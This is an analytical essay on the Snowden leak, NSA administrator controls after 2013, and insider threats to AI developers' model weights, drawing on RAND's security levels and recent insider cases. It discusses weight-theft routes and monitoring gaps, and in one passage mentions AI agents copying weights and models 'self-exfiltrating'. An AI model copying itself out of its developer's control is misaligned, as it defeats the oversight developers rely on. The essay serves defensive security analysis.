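The journalist Charlie Savage, whom emptywheel quotes, wrote that investigators had established only that Snowden "touched" about 1.5 million files, essentially those that his search program had indexed. Savage may be too cautious, because the committee wrote that Snowden downloaded the blank documents, and there is no obvious reason why he would have downloaded those and only indexed the rest. But even if he downloaded all the files, that doesn't prove he took them all with him.

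emptywheel traces the 1.5 million to the Defense Intelligence Agency and suspects that the agency produced the largest number it could. Members of Congress were looking for damaging information about Snowden at the time and wanted more money for the Pentagon. Leaving out the blank documents made the total a fifth smaller, however, which is an odd choice for anyone trying to inflate it. emptywheel's answer is that including them would have looked foolish and would have shown that Snowden took things he never meant to leak. That may be right, but an analyst with no such motive would also have left out blank pages.

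Other intelligence agencies sorted the documents by the strength of the evidence. According to the House Intelligence Committee, their first tier contained documents already in the press. The second contained unpublished documents that, judging from the forensic evidence, Snowden would have collected along with the published ones. The third, according to emptywheel, contained documents he had accessed in some way, though censors removed most of the definition. The sizes of the second and third tiers are secret. This method is better than giving a single total, which would count a file that Snowden's software may only have opened the same as one that a newspaper has printed.

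The number he gave to journalists is much smaller. Barton Gellman, in The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report*, named four recipients of archives: himself, Poitras, Greenwald and Ewen MacAskill of The Guardian. Greenwald and Poitras each got the full archive in Hong Kong, according to Koop. MacAskill said in Computer Weekly's *Why only 1% of the Snowden Archive will ever be published* that he got a memory stick with tens of thousands of documents from the NSA and its British partner, GCHQ. ICLMG's *Snowden Archive*, a collection maintained by a Canadian civil liberties coalition, estimates that Snowden handed over 50,000 files, the low end of the range of 50,000 to 200,000 that General Alexander gave in November 2013.

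The press has published about 1,200 of the documents, or 0.08 percent of 1.5 million, according to Electrospaces' *New details from the Snowden files found by the Libroot collective* (2026).

Yet people often put the published share at about one percent. MacAskill did not dispute that figure, and AP reported in 2018 that the top US counterintelligence official had used it for the share of what Snowden took. One percent of 1.5 million would be 15,000 documents, more than twelve times the number published. If 1,200 documents are one percent, the whole collection contains

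1,200 ÷ 0.01 = 120,000 documents,

which is well within Alexander's range. The one percent therefore works as a share of what the journalists received, but not as a share of what the House committee says Snowden removed.

### What Snowden says he handed over

In October 2013, Snowden told The New York Times that he had given all his documents to the journalists he met in Hong Kong and had taken none to Russia. Time reported that he said he kept no copies because keeping them "wouldn't serve the public interest", and that there was "a zero percent chance" the Russians or Chinese had received any. His memoir doesn't give the number of documents. The House committee wrote that he "insists he has not shared the full cache of 1.5 million" with anyone, which leaves it unclear whether he accepts the figure.

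Against this, the committee cited a member of the Russian parliament who said in 2016 that "Snowden did share intelligence" with the Russian government. Snowden replied that the broadcaster had cut the speaker off before he could add that he was speculating, according to The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016). The remark is weak evidence in any case, because the published text doesn't show how the politician would have known.

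According to a 2017 Harper's Magazine story that Koop cites, Snowden mailed encrypted backup copies of the files to four people on May 10, 2013, five days before he asked for leave. If the story is right, his account of a single handover in Hong Kong is incomplete, because copies went out before the meetings there and to people other than the journalists he met. The story doesn't contradict his statement that he took nothing to Russia, and the recipients may not have been able to read the files.

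Snowden also said that he "carefully evaluated every single document I disclosed". The 22,000 or so reports of intercepted messages that he gave Gellman make this hard to believe. Reading them at one minute each would have taken 367 hours. If he obtained them through the Booz Allen job and finished reading them by June 2, when he met the first journalists, he would have had to read for nearly six hours every day from March 30. Many of the reports contained several messages, so a minute would often have been too short. When the television host John Oliver asked him in April 2015 whether he had read every document, Snowden said only, "I do understand what I turned over".

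MacAskill told Computer Weekly that Snowden had asked from the start for stories about mass surveillance, not operational matters, and had opposed publishing the documents in bulk. But the archive included operational documents, so Snowden left it to the reporters to withhold them.

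## What the NSA changed for administrators, and what auditors found, 2013 to 2018

The NSA began changing the rules for its administrators while Snowden was still in Hong Kong. On June 18, 2013, thirteen days after Greenwald's first article, General Alexander told Congress that the agency was working on a two-person rule for systems administrators and on a way to block people from taking information out of its systems. He called it "work in progress" and said investigators did not yet have all the facts, according to the hearing transcript, *House Select Intelligence Committee Holds Hearing on Disclosure of National Security Agency* (2013).

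Alexander said that part of an administrator's job is to "set the conditions, the auditing and stuff" on a system. An administrator who steals files may therefore have set up the log that should record the theft, so the log can't be the only safeguard. This is the best argument for having a second person present.

Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions* described a version of the two-person rule in which two people of comparable authority and experience would have to be present before anyone opened highly sensitive data, even for maintenance. The second person needs that experience to follow what the administrator is doing, rather than only confirm that he was there. In an interview that Rappler carried later that month, Alexander said the NSA would also start tracking what its administrators did and took.

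He announced a more drastic change on August 8. He told a conference in New York that the agency was cutting its system administrators by about 90 percent, though "not fast enough", and automating much of their work, according to *NSA to cut system administrators by 90 percent to limit data access* (2013), a Reuters story reposted by Equipo Nizkor.

The two plans work against each other, because a two-person rule needs more administrators. Alexander had put their number at about 1,000, so the cut would have left 100. If every task took two people, those 100 could do the work of only 50, and automation would have to take over 95 percent of the work instead of 90. If only a fifth of the tasks needed a second person, the remaining staff could do the work of

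100 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 83

administrators, and automation would have to cover about 92 percent. Schneier warned that two-person control can double personnel costs, but it costs much less if somebody can work out which tasks are dangerous enough to need it.

### The House committee's three measures

The House Intelligence Committee thought that "relatively simple changes" would have greatly reduced or stopped the theft: automatically detecting misuse of scraping tools, disabling removable media for staff who didn't need it, and requiring two-person control of transfers.

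Detecting the scraping tools could have exposed Snowden earliest, in July 2012. But it would not have caught his searches of colleagues' drives or his use of a borrowed certificate, and anyone following up an alert about Heartbeat might have found only an authorized project. A simpler rule would let only approved accounts run scraping tools, so nobody would have to judge whether a particular use was malicious, though Snowden's account might well have been approved.

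Disabling removable media doesn't require anyone to interpret an alert. Physically removing disc drives makes sense because an administrator may be able to reverse a software setting. It is hard to decide who needs a drive, since an administrator can usually give a work reason for having one.

After Snowden moved to Booz Allen, he went back to his old desk to take files out, so a rule based only on his new job would have disabled the wrong computer. The NSA would also have had to check his old workstation when he changed jobs.

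Two-person control of transfers is the strongest of the three, because it applies to a stolen file however the thief collected it. It would have applied from August 2012 to May 2013. But it depends on the second person following the rules, and at least one of Snowden's colleagues was willing to break them for him.

The second person also can't read everything. Suppose a colleague has to approve a transfer of 5,000 files and opens 20 of them at random. If 500 of the files shouldn't leave, the chance that he opens at least one of them is

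1 − 0.90²⁰ ≈ 88 percent.

If only 50 shouldn't leave, the chance falls to

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 percent.

A thief could therefore hide a few documents in a legitimate transfer and probably go undetected. But after ten such transfers, there is about an 87 percent chance that a colleague has opened a stolen file, and removing 1.5 million documents at 50 a time would take 30,000 transfers. Even careless checks make theft on that scale very hard, although they may not stop someone who wants only the 50 most important documents.

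This assumes that the control covers every computer that can write to removable media. The NSA had overlooked the loophole in Snowden's thin-on-thick workstation, and it could have done so again when it installed new controls. The committee's claim is reasonable if the NSA had disabled most drives and put the rest under two-person control, but too strong if the NSA had only added detection of scraping tools.

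### Secure the Net

In June 2013 the NSA began a programme of security improvements called Secure the Net. The programme eventually had 40 initiatives, which the agency divided into tighter controls on computer systems, tighter controls on data and closer oversight of staff. According to the House Intelligence Committee, the programme included two-person control of transfers by removable media. Censors removed most of the list of initiatives from the published documents.

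In a classified annex to the intelligence act for fiscal 2014, Congress directed the NSA to apply a two-person rule to all its Tier 3 systems administrators and some in Tier 2. The tiers sort administrators by level of access, and the wording implies that Tier 3 has the most. Congress also told the Director of National Intelligence to try to reduce the number of Tier 3 administrators across the agencies.

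Alexander's successor had until June 2015 to finish the whole programme. In July 2014 many of the initiatives were still unfinished, including relatively simple ones such as two-stage controls for administrators. In June 2015 the NSA told the congressional intelligence committees that it had completed 34 of the 40, and in August 2016 four remained. These figures depend on what the NSA counted as complete.

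### What the Pentagon auditors found

The Department of Defense Inspector General checked seven of the initiatives between January and July 2016, after Congress asked whether the NSA had fixed the weaknesses Snowden exploited. The auditors picked initiatives they thought carried a higher risk. They visited the NSA's headquarters, its Texas centre, the Utah Data Center and a research laboratory at North Carolina State University, but not Hawaii. They did not choose the sites statistically, so their findings can't give a failure rate for the whole agency.

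The New York Times obtained the report through a freedom of information lawsuit (Kahn, 2017, *New York Times Publishes Declassified Report on Post-Snowden Reforms*). Censors blacked out the numbers of users but left the conclusions readable.

| Initiative | Auditors' conclusion | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| New model for system administration | Effective | The NSA defined tiers of access and types of privileged user |
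| Count of systems administrators | Effective | The NSA sorted them into tiers and removed rights that some users didn't need |
| Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly effective | Server racks stood unlocked at three sites |
| Two-stage login for administrators | Partly effective | It did not cover all high-risk users |
| Monitoring of privileged users | Not effective | The technology did not cover all of them |
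| Fewer privileged users | Not effective | The number rose |
| Fewer data transfer agents | Not effective | The number rose |

The two-person initiative in the table covers access to server rooms. The House committee recommended a separate two-person control on transfers, which was not among the seven initiatives. Snowden copied files over the network from a desk, and no published account has him entering a server room. The audit therefore can't show whether the NSA had put in place the control most likely to have stopped him.

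The machine rooms still matter because someone who can touch a server may be able to take its disks, regardless of software permissions. The NSA followed consistent procedures for deciding who could enter, but the controls inside were weaker. The auditors saw unlocked racks in Texas, Utah and North Carolina, and the NSA had no guidance on managing the keys. Locked racks would protect the servers even if two people who entered together then separated.

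Two-stage login requires an administrator to prove his identity in at least two separate ways. Officials told the auditors they had followed no formal process for deciding which Tier 2 administrators to include first. The initiative might not have protected the password Snowden captured, because it covered only administrators and the NSA described the password's owner simply as a civilian employee.

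The most serious finding is that the NSA did not monitor every privileged user, since Alexander had promised in June 2013 to track administrators. The sites the auditors visited included Fort Meade, where officials had said that monitoring would almost certainly have caught Snowden. The published text doesn't identify the users the software missed, so the NSA may have covered the most powerful users and left out others.

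### Counting the people with access

Before the theft, the NSA did not know how many privileged users it had. Officials told the Department of Defense Inspector General that their first figure came from a spreadsheet they kept by hand and no longer had. The agency also kept its list of data transfer agents by hand, and that file became corrupted in the months before Snowden's disclosures.

In *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden*, Schneier quoted Marcy Wheeler, the journalist who runs emptywheel. She suggested that someone at the NSA had made the records unavailable, that they had never really existed, or that an adversary had made them unusable to hide who else could take files. The auditors reported no evidence of tampering. Neglect is more likely, because people often lose or damage files they maintain by hand.

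One of Schneier's readers objected that the agency could have pulled a list of privileged users from its computers. That works for a single server, but the NSA had many separate systems, and somebody would have had to collect the lists and match several accounts to one person. Data transfer agents also need an official's approval, which a server's list of accounts may not record.

After the theft, from July to September 2013, the NSA took privileged access away from some users and made them e-mail a justification to get it back. Its deputy chief information officer called the choice of users arbitrary. The agency recorded the reduction as complete in July, when people were still applying to regain access. It did not finish its separate count of administrators until August.

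In January 2014 the NSA started over with its data transfer agents and required everyone who wanted the authority to apply. By March it had received fewer applications than its original estimate of the number of agents, so it declared that it had reduced the number, although it had admitted that nothing supported the estimate. For example, if the NSA had guessed that it had 1,000 agents and then received 700 applications, it would have reported a cut of 30 percent. But if the true number before the theft had been 650, the total would have risen by about 8 percent.

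The number of approved transfer agents rose over the next twelve months. The number of privileged users also increased steadily after re-enrolment began, according to figures the auditors tracked to May 2016. The deputy chief information officer said the new process for transfer agents was meant to identify and vet them, not to reduce their number. That is a worthwhile aim, since a long list the NSA could check was better than a short one based on guesswork. But the initiative the NSA had reported as complete was supposed to reduce the numbers.

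It is unclear whether the NSA made the 90 percent cut in systems administrators that Alexander had announced. FCW wrote that the agency had "culled" them, and the auditors confirmed that some people lost rights they didn't need. Privileged users also include network administrators and others, so their total could rise while the number of systems administrators fell. But no published figure shows a drop close to 90 percent.

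### Why administrator numbers are hard to cut

In *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins*, Schneier (2013) asked whether anybody knew an administrator who thought 90 percent of the job could be automated. He wrote that an agency with so many computers would need thousands of trusted people to run them. In another essay that month, he called limiting the number of trusted people the best defence and gave Alexander's plan as an example. The two views are compatible if Alexander's aim was right but his target was unrealistic.

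Part of the difficulty is that somebody has to be available when a system fails. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one administrator on duty all the time takes at least

168 ÷ 40 = 4.2

people working 40 hours each, or about five with holidays and illness. If two have to be on duty so that one can check the other, the site needs about ten. Alexander said in June 2013 that the NSA had administrators at all its complexes around the world, according to The Washington Times. Unless headquarters can repair a site's systems remotely, each site needs a minimum staff however much routine work the agency automates.

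Automated systems also need administrators. A program that installs software on 500 servers must have rights on all 500, and in practice anyone who can change the program has those rights too. The NSA would have fewer people with access, but some of them could do more damage.

Suppose 1,000 administrators can each reach 1 percent of the agency's files, and the NSA replaces them with 100 who can each reach 10 percent. If the chance that any one administrator steals files stays the same, a theft becomes about ten times less likely but ten times larger, so the expected loss does not change. The agency gains only if it vets and watches the smaller group more closely or limits what each of them can reach. The tiered model the NSA introduced in December 2014 was meant to impose such limits, and it may have been more useful than cutting the number of administrators.

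The way an agency grants access also tends to increase the number of privileged users. Each applicant knows why he needs access, and an official who refuses may delay an urgent repair but can rarely point to a theft the refusal prevented. The auditors recommended that the NSA make its approvers follow consistent procedures based on what the work required, and regularly compare the number of privileged users with the number it needed.

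The NSA's work was also growing. The agency told the auditors that it was doing most of the technical work on a new computing environment for all the intelligence agencies, and that its staff had to keep adapting systems as its priorities changed.

### The NSA's reply

The NSA agreed with all the recommendations, but the Department of Defense Inspector General found its responses to three of them incomplete. For example, the agency's plan to extend two-stage login still left out some system and network administrators.

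The NSA and the auditors argued most about how the agency had gone about the work. The deputy chief information officer had repeatedly told the auditors that the agency was more concerned with taking action than with assessing specific risks and planning how to reduce them. The NSA asked the auditors to reword the sentence reporting this to reflect its "sense of urgency". The auditors accepted that the agency had acted under pressure, but kept the sentence and said the NSA should have had a strategy.

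The NSA's defence is convincing for the summer of 2013, when the agency didn't yet know everything Snowden had done and another administrator might have been copying files while it planned. The defence is less convincing for the following years. The agency didn't assess the risks to its systems until April 2016, and officials said they had sometimes written the internal report on an initiative after declaring the initiative complete.

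The agency also objected that the auditors seemed to expect it to eliminate the risk from insiders. It wrote that there are "no silver bullets" in network security and described its progress as "a good news story". The auditors agreed that nobody could eliminate the risk, but thought the NSA could have reduced it further. Their argument was stronger, because an agency can lock a server rack or keep an accurate list without having perfect security.

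### Later findings, 2018 to 2021

In July 2018, the NSA's inspector general published a report to Congress for the first time. According to a Daily Beast story reposted on the Interesting People mailing list, the report found, among other things, that the agency had not carried out plans for two-person access to data centres and equipment rooms. The NSA (2018) welcomed the report in a statement.

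The NSA Office of the Inspector General's next *Semi-Annual Report to Congress*, covering April to September 2018, described two-person access as "not properly implemented" and added that staff did not properly scan removable media for viruses. Auditors also checked ten systems and found that several lacked an owner, a security officer or a systems administrator.

The same two findings appeared in the report for October 2018 to March 2019, according to ClearanceJobs' *NSA's Insider Threat Program Shows Shortcomings* (2019). Christopher Burgess, a former CIA officer, found them again in a later report. The inspector general was probably carrying old items forward rather than finding the problem again each time, since the 2018 report lists the findings under open recommendations and the later reports use nearly identical wording. The repetition does show that the NSA was slow to close the recommendations.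 At the end of September 2018, 369 of the 569 open recommendations from inspections of all kinds were overdue, 110 of them by more than a year.

An audit for fiscal 2018 was more favourable. It rated the NSA's control of identities and access at level 3 out of 5, and no area the auditors examined scored higher, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Audit Finds FISMA Challenges*.

The findings on removable media relate more directly to Snowden's methods than those on machine rooms. Virus scans mainly protect a network from what people bring in, so better scanning would not have stopped him from carrying files out. But according to Burgess, the NSA had also not yet acted on earlier recommendations about policing and managing the use of removable media, and a review of the subject was due to begin by December 30, 2021.

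## Who can reach an AI developer's model weights

AI developers also depend on people who maintain the computers everyone else uses, and those computers hold model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and five colleagues for the research organisation RAND, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without paying to train it. The thief still needs computers to run it on and must know its architecture, meaning how its parts fit together, but may be able to work that out from the weights.

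A thief also escapes the developer's restrictions. A developer can close the account of a customer who asks for help with a weapon, but it can't control a copy on someone else's computers. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), many of a model's safeguards are in the weights, so a thief could strip them out and pass on an unrestricted version.

### Where the weights sit

During training, a large number of chips hold the weights in memory and adjust them slightly, over and over again. The training software regularly saves all the weights to disk as a checkpoint, so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. If a run lasts 90 days and the software saves a checkpoint every six hours, it produces

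90 × 4 = 360 checkpoints,

and the 28 from the last week are probably almost as useful to a thief as the finished model.

After training, the developer stores the weights on servers, usually encrypted, and loads copies wherever somebody needs the model. RAND lists four such places besides the training system. Researchers use copies to study the model or train it further, the developer's staff use it for their work, and the public uses it over the internet. Some customers also run the model on their own computers, where their administrators may be able to reach the weights too.

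RAND also warns of untracked copies, such as backups, old checkpoints and a copy that a researcher meant to delete. The protection on the original weights doesn't extend to these copies, just as the protection on restricted NSA reports didn't extend to copies saved on an analyst's personal drive.

Encrypting the stored weights doesn't normally protect them while the model is running. A model produces text by multiplying numbers that represent the user's words by its weights, billions of times. If the input is 4 and the weight is 0.5, the chip has to calculate 2, which it can't do with an encrypted version of 0.5. The software therefore decrypts the weights as it loads them, and an administrator with full rights over the machine can usually read them from its memory.

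Other programs on the machine may also be able to read the model's weights. In January 2024, researchers revealed a flaw in graphics chips, called LeftoverLocals, that let one program extract another's data from the chip's memory, possibly including weights. One remedy is confidential computing, in which the chip decrypts data only inside a sealed area that the machine's administrator can't read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured it, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use with AI chips.

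### The people and programs with access

An AI developer's infrastructure engineers have the job most like the one Snowden held at Dell. They run the storage servers, restart training after a crash and copy weights to new machines. Some may also manage the encryption keys.

Many developers rent their computers from cloud companies, whose employees look after the hardware. RAND includes cleaners and maintenance workers among the people who could attach a device to a server. Suppliers may have network access, for example when outside specialists help configure servers.

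RAND was particularly concerned about "break glass" access, which lets certain people bypass the normal controls in an emergency or to meet a legal demand. These people may work in operations or the legal department, and some can obtain every relevant encryption key. They are attractive targets because their access bypasses many other defences, and some know little about computer security.

Some programs also need access to the weights. A service that starts extra servers when demand rises has to copy the weights to each one, and anyone who can change that service may be able to send the weights elsewhere.

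AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) now do much of the engineering at the leading developers. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out why a training run keeps crashing. The agent may have to open checkpoints, change settings and restart the run, so somebody gives its account permission to do all three. The agent keeps that permission until somebody withdraws it, just as employees keep old access when they change jobs.

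*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that AI models used inside a developer amplify the threat from insiders. For example, an employee could tell an agent to copy the weights. If the log shows only the agent's account, investigators can't tell from it who gave the instruction, much as with the certificate Snowden borrowed. The copying may also go unnoticed, because an agent that regularly handles checkpoints looks as normal as an approved service like Heartbeat.

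An agent might also copy the weights without being asked. The European Union's Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Under the Code, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), developers must guard against misuse by insiders and against "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of their control.

### RAND's attack routes and security levels

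Nevo and his colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including 14 from leading AI companies but only two specialists in insider threats. They listed 38 ways to steal weights. Five work through people or organisations: bribing or persuading an employee, extorting an employee, getting the attacker's own candidate hired, gaining leverage over the company, and obtaining access with its leaders' approval.

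The experts also estimated how likely a single attempt was to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. They gave a well-equipped criminal group a 60 to 80 percent chance of succeeding through bribery or persuasion, but at most a 20 percent chance of getting a candidate hired. They gave the most capable states a more than 80 percent chance with either method. These figures are rough, untested averages of opinion.

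RAND argues that recruiting an insider is easier than many people assume, because the recruiter doesn't have to say whom he works for. He can pose as someone who shares the employee's views, perhaps that AI is advancing too fast or that the company is too secretive. The employee may then hand over the weights believing he is serving that cause.

Several of the other routes resemble things Snowden did, including tricking people out of their credentials, finding less secure copies and exploiting badly configured systems. But RAND mentions Snowden only once, in a passage about weaknesses that the NSA deliberately put into encryption products. Its examples of human infiltration are mostly people who spied for foreign governments, such as Robert Hanssen of the FBI and the British intelligence officer Kim Philby. Snowden's absence from these examples is odd, because he is the obvious example of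 an administrator who copied files in bulk, and there is no good public evidence that anyone recruited him.

RAND's five security levels account for an insider like Snowden. Each level describes the attackers a system should be able to stop and roughly what resources they have.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Typical resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
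| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups, in most of their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

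RAND's security levels don't cover insiders until SL3, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. A company could therefore follow good industry practice, keep out most opportunistic hackers and still be open to theft by one of its own administrators. In 2024, RAND thought no developer could yet reach SL5.

At SL3, RAND would let no more than 100 people run their own programs on the weights, over a connection that limits what comes out. No more than 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and no more than 20 could make copies. Some of the experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought so large a cut was unnecessary or impractical.

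Those who wanted low numbers have simple arithmetic on their side. Suppose that each person with access has a 0.1 percent chance of stealing the weights in a given year, independently of the others. With 1,000 people, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

The chance of a theft is about 10 percent with 100 people and about 2 percent with 20. A smaller group does reduce the expected loss, because one person who can copy the weights can already take the whole model. An NSA administrator, by contrast, might have gained access to more files after a staff cut.

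Later work has built on RAND's levels without replacing them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that promised measures based on RAND's report, but only "if and when" its models proved proficient in certain dangerous areas. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had committed to protecting weights against criminal groups and insiders, while others had made no public security commitments.

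The most direct successor, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), applies the five levels to the techniques and know-how that make AI models better, rather than to model weights. It identifies 44 ways of stealing these techniques and know-how, and treats the protection of weights as a foundation to build on.

### How weights differ from the NSA's files

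Snowden gathered many small documents from many servers, whereas a model's weights are a few very large files. This makes the weights easier to protect, because the developer can restrict where they are stored and watch those places closely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping a model's weights in the data centre that trained it and perhaps a few others. The NSA could hardly have done the same with documents that thousands of people needed to share. A developer loses this advantage if it has lost track of some of its checkpoints.

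The size of the files matters less than one might expect. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Snowden's 1.5 million documents, at an assumed one megabyte each, would take up 1.5 terabytes, and an ordinary portable drive can hold either. RAND expects the size of the weights to make theft easier to detect or prevent, which is reasonable if the thief has to send them over a slow or closely watched connection. At one gigabit per second, though, the 2 terabytes would take

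(2 × 10¹² × 8) ÷ 10⁹ = 16,000 seconds,

or less than four and a half hours.

Snowden's colleagues had about ten months to question his downloading, but someone who copies model weights overnight may be gone before an analyst reads the alert.

However, a thief needs nearly all of a model's weights, so interrupting the theft could make the stolen copy worthless. If the NSA had stopped Snowden after 1 percent of his downloads, he would still have had 15,000 readable documents. A model passes each piece of text through a series of layers, each working on the previous layer's output, so a copy missing a fifth of its layers will probably produce nonsense. RAND was unsure whether a thief could make any real use of 1 percent of a model's weights.

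But the thief doesn't need an exact copy. Models still work fairly well when each weight takes up only four bits, a quarter of the space in this example. Many large models also consist partly of separate sub-networks, called experts, and use only some of them for each word. For this reason RAND thought that even 25 percent of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities. A quarter of the trillion weights, at four bits each, comes to

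0.25 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 125 gigabytes,

which fits on a USB stick. RAND accordingly advised developers to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than they look.

Researchers use models as often as NSA analysts used shared files, but they don't always need the same kind of access. An analyst has to read a report to use it, and once it is on her screen she can copy it or remember what it said. Most people who work with a model only need to send it text and get text back, which they can do without opening the files that contain the weights. This is probably the defender's greatest advantage, because the developer can let many people use a model while giving very few of them the means to copy it.

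Some research requires the weights themselves. Popular software for finding faults in models, or for studying how they work internally, gives its users full access to the weights. These researchers open the weights as routinely as Snowden opened SharePoint documents, so a log entry of it is not evidence of theft.

Infrastructure engineers can most easily disguise theft as routine work, since they may have to copy complete sets of weights when the developer opens a data centre or adds servers. This work resembles the file transfers that hid Snowden's copying. But weights, unlike documents, have few legitimate destinations, so a copy sent to an unfamiliar computer should be much easier to notice than a report on an employee's personal drive, provided that somebody checks destinations.

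The two kinds of theft may also attract different people. Journalists wanted Snowden's documents because they showed what the NSA was doing. Weights reveal very little about how a company behaves, so an employee who wanted to expose wrongdoing would do better to take emails and memos. Weights are more useful to someone who wants to run or sell the model, or who believes everybody should have it.

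Algorithmic insights resemble the NSA's files much more than model weights do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that these insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that a thief can sometimes pick one up from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Even a small share of them may be valuable. A developer that guards its weights perfectly could still lose much of its know-how the way the NSA lost its documents.

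### Insider cases at AI developers in 2025 and 2026

Several cases of alleged misconduct by insiders at AI developers became public in 2025 and 2026. The published allegations in the three cases described here do not include theft of model weights.

In September 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that departing employees had taken confidential information, including source code. Federal judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI amend it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she wrote that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI itself.

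The amended suit concerned a former senior engineer at xAI and information about its chatbot, Grok. Lin found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced him to reveal any of it, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reported that she dismissed the case for good in June. Her rulings were about OpenAI's conduct, so they don't settle whether any of the employees took files. xAI has separately sued a former engineer who had planned to join OpenAI.

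OpenAI has made a similar complaint about a former employee. According to *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company alleges that the employee sent more than 100 files about an unreleased hardware device to personal accounts and pitched the device to Apple. The files did not concern a model.

The most serious of the three cases also involves OpenAI. On September 30, 2026, the company found an audio recorder in an executive conference room, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer the following week, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting conversations or trying to (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, Associated Press). OpenAI said it had evidence that he planned to hide more recorders around the building, but no indication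 that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

According to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*, the engineer had worked on the product team, and a court kept him in custody after prosecutors cited his "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia". No court has yet decided whether he is guilty. If the charge is true, he was trying to obtain executives' conversations with one another, which no control on the model weights would have protected.

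The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one leading model, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly, citing news reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. These statements can both be true if "theft" excludes leaks by people who received the weights legitimately.

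The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. Snowden's theft became public because he gave the documents to journalists, but someone who runs a stolen model in private has good reason to keep the theft secret. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Another reason these cases involved code, product files and conversations rather than model weights is that an engineer who moves to a rival can use code and ideas immediately, while the rival would find it hard to sell a competitor's model unnoticed. It may also be that few of the people involved could reach the weights, but the published accounts don't establish what access they had.

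## How AI developers restrict administrators, 2024 to 2026

AI developers protect model weights from their own administrators with safeguards that are mostly older than AI. Each would have interfered with a different part of Snowden's copying, and each has gaps.

### Listing the copies and the accounts

A developer can't protect a copy of the weights that it has forgotten about, so a central inventory records each copy's location, purpose, responsible person and deletion date. A second list covers every account that can open a copy, including the accounts that programs use.

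Somebody has to check the lists against the machines. If the inventory has 40 copies and a weekly scan of the company's storage finds 43, the security staff need an explanation for the other three. The scan can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so the scan should also report any very large unregistered file.

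Such a scan might have flagged the files Snowden collected on his drive at NSA Hawaii. Stray model weights should be easier to spot than stray documents because they are larger, although training data can be just as large.

### Access for one task at a time

Snowden had administrator rights at all times for about a year. An AI developer can instead give an engineer access to a model's weights for one task and withdraw it automatically a few hours later.

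Suppose 20 engineers have permanent access. Together they have

20 × 8,760 = 175,200 hours

of access a year. If each of them really needs the weights twice a month for four hours, the total falls to

20 × 24 × 4 = 1,920 hours,

or about 1 percent. Someone who steals an engineer's credentials will then usually find that they don't open the weights. It also solves the problem of old permissions, because an engineer who changes jobs has none left to keep.

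In October 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published non-binding plans to end "persistent, high-privilege access to model weights". The update history of its safety policy includes these plans (Anthropic, 2026). By May 2025 the company was running a system that grants temporary access. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically.

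The security key works much like a smart card. The system sends it a random number, which it signs without revealing its secret key. Such a key would probably have limited Snowden's use of his colleague's password.

Time limits on access do little to stop an engineer who requests it in order to steal a model, since a few hours can be long enough to copy one. The main obstacle is the second person who approves the request, but that person normally doesn't watch what the engineer does with the access. "Copying checkpoints to the new cluster" would sound as reasonable to the approver as Snowden's network maintenance did to his colleagues.

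A stricter form of two-person control requires the second person to approve a specific program. The engineer writes a script to move the checkpoints, a colleague reads it, and a separate machine runs exactly that script, so the engineer never opens the files. A colleague can check the destination in a 50-line script much more reliably than he can inspect thousands of outgoing documents. Anthropic's 2024 plans were a step toward this, since they combined approval by several people with compulsory review of the code that runs its live systems.

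### Keeping the keys from the administrator

Encrypting the stored model weights and giving the key to someone other than the storage administrator guards against the kind of access Snowden used to search his colleagues' drives.

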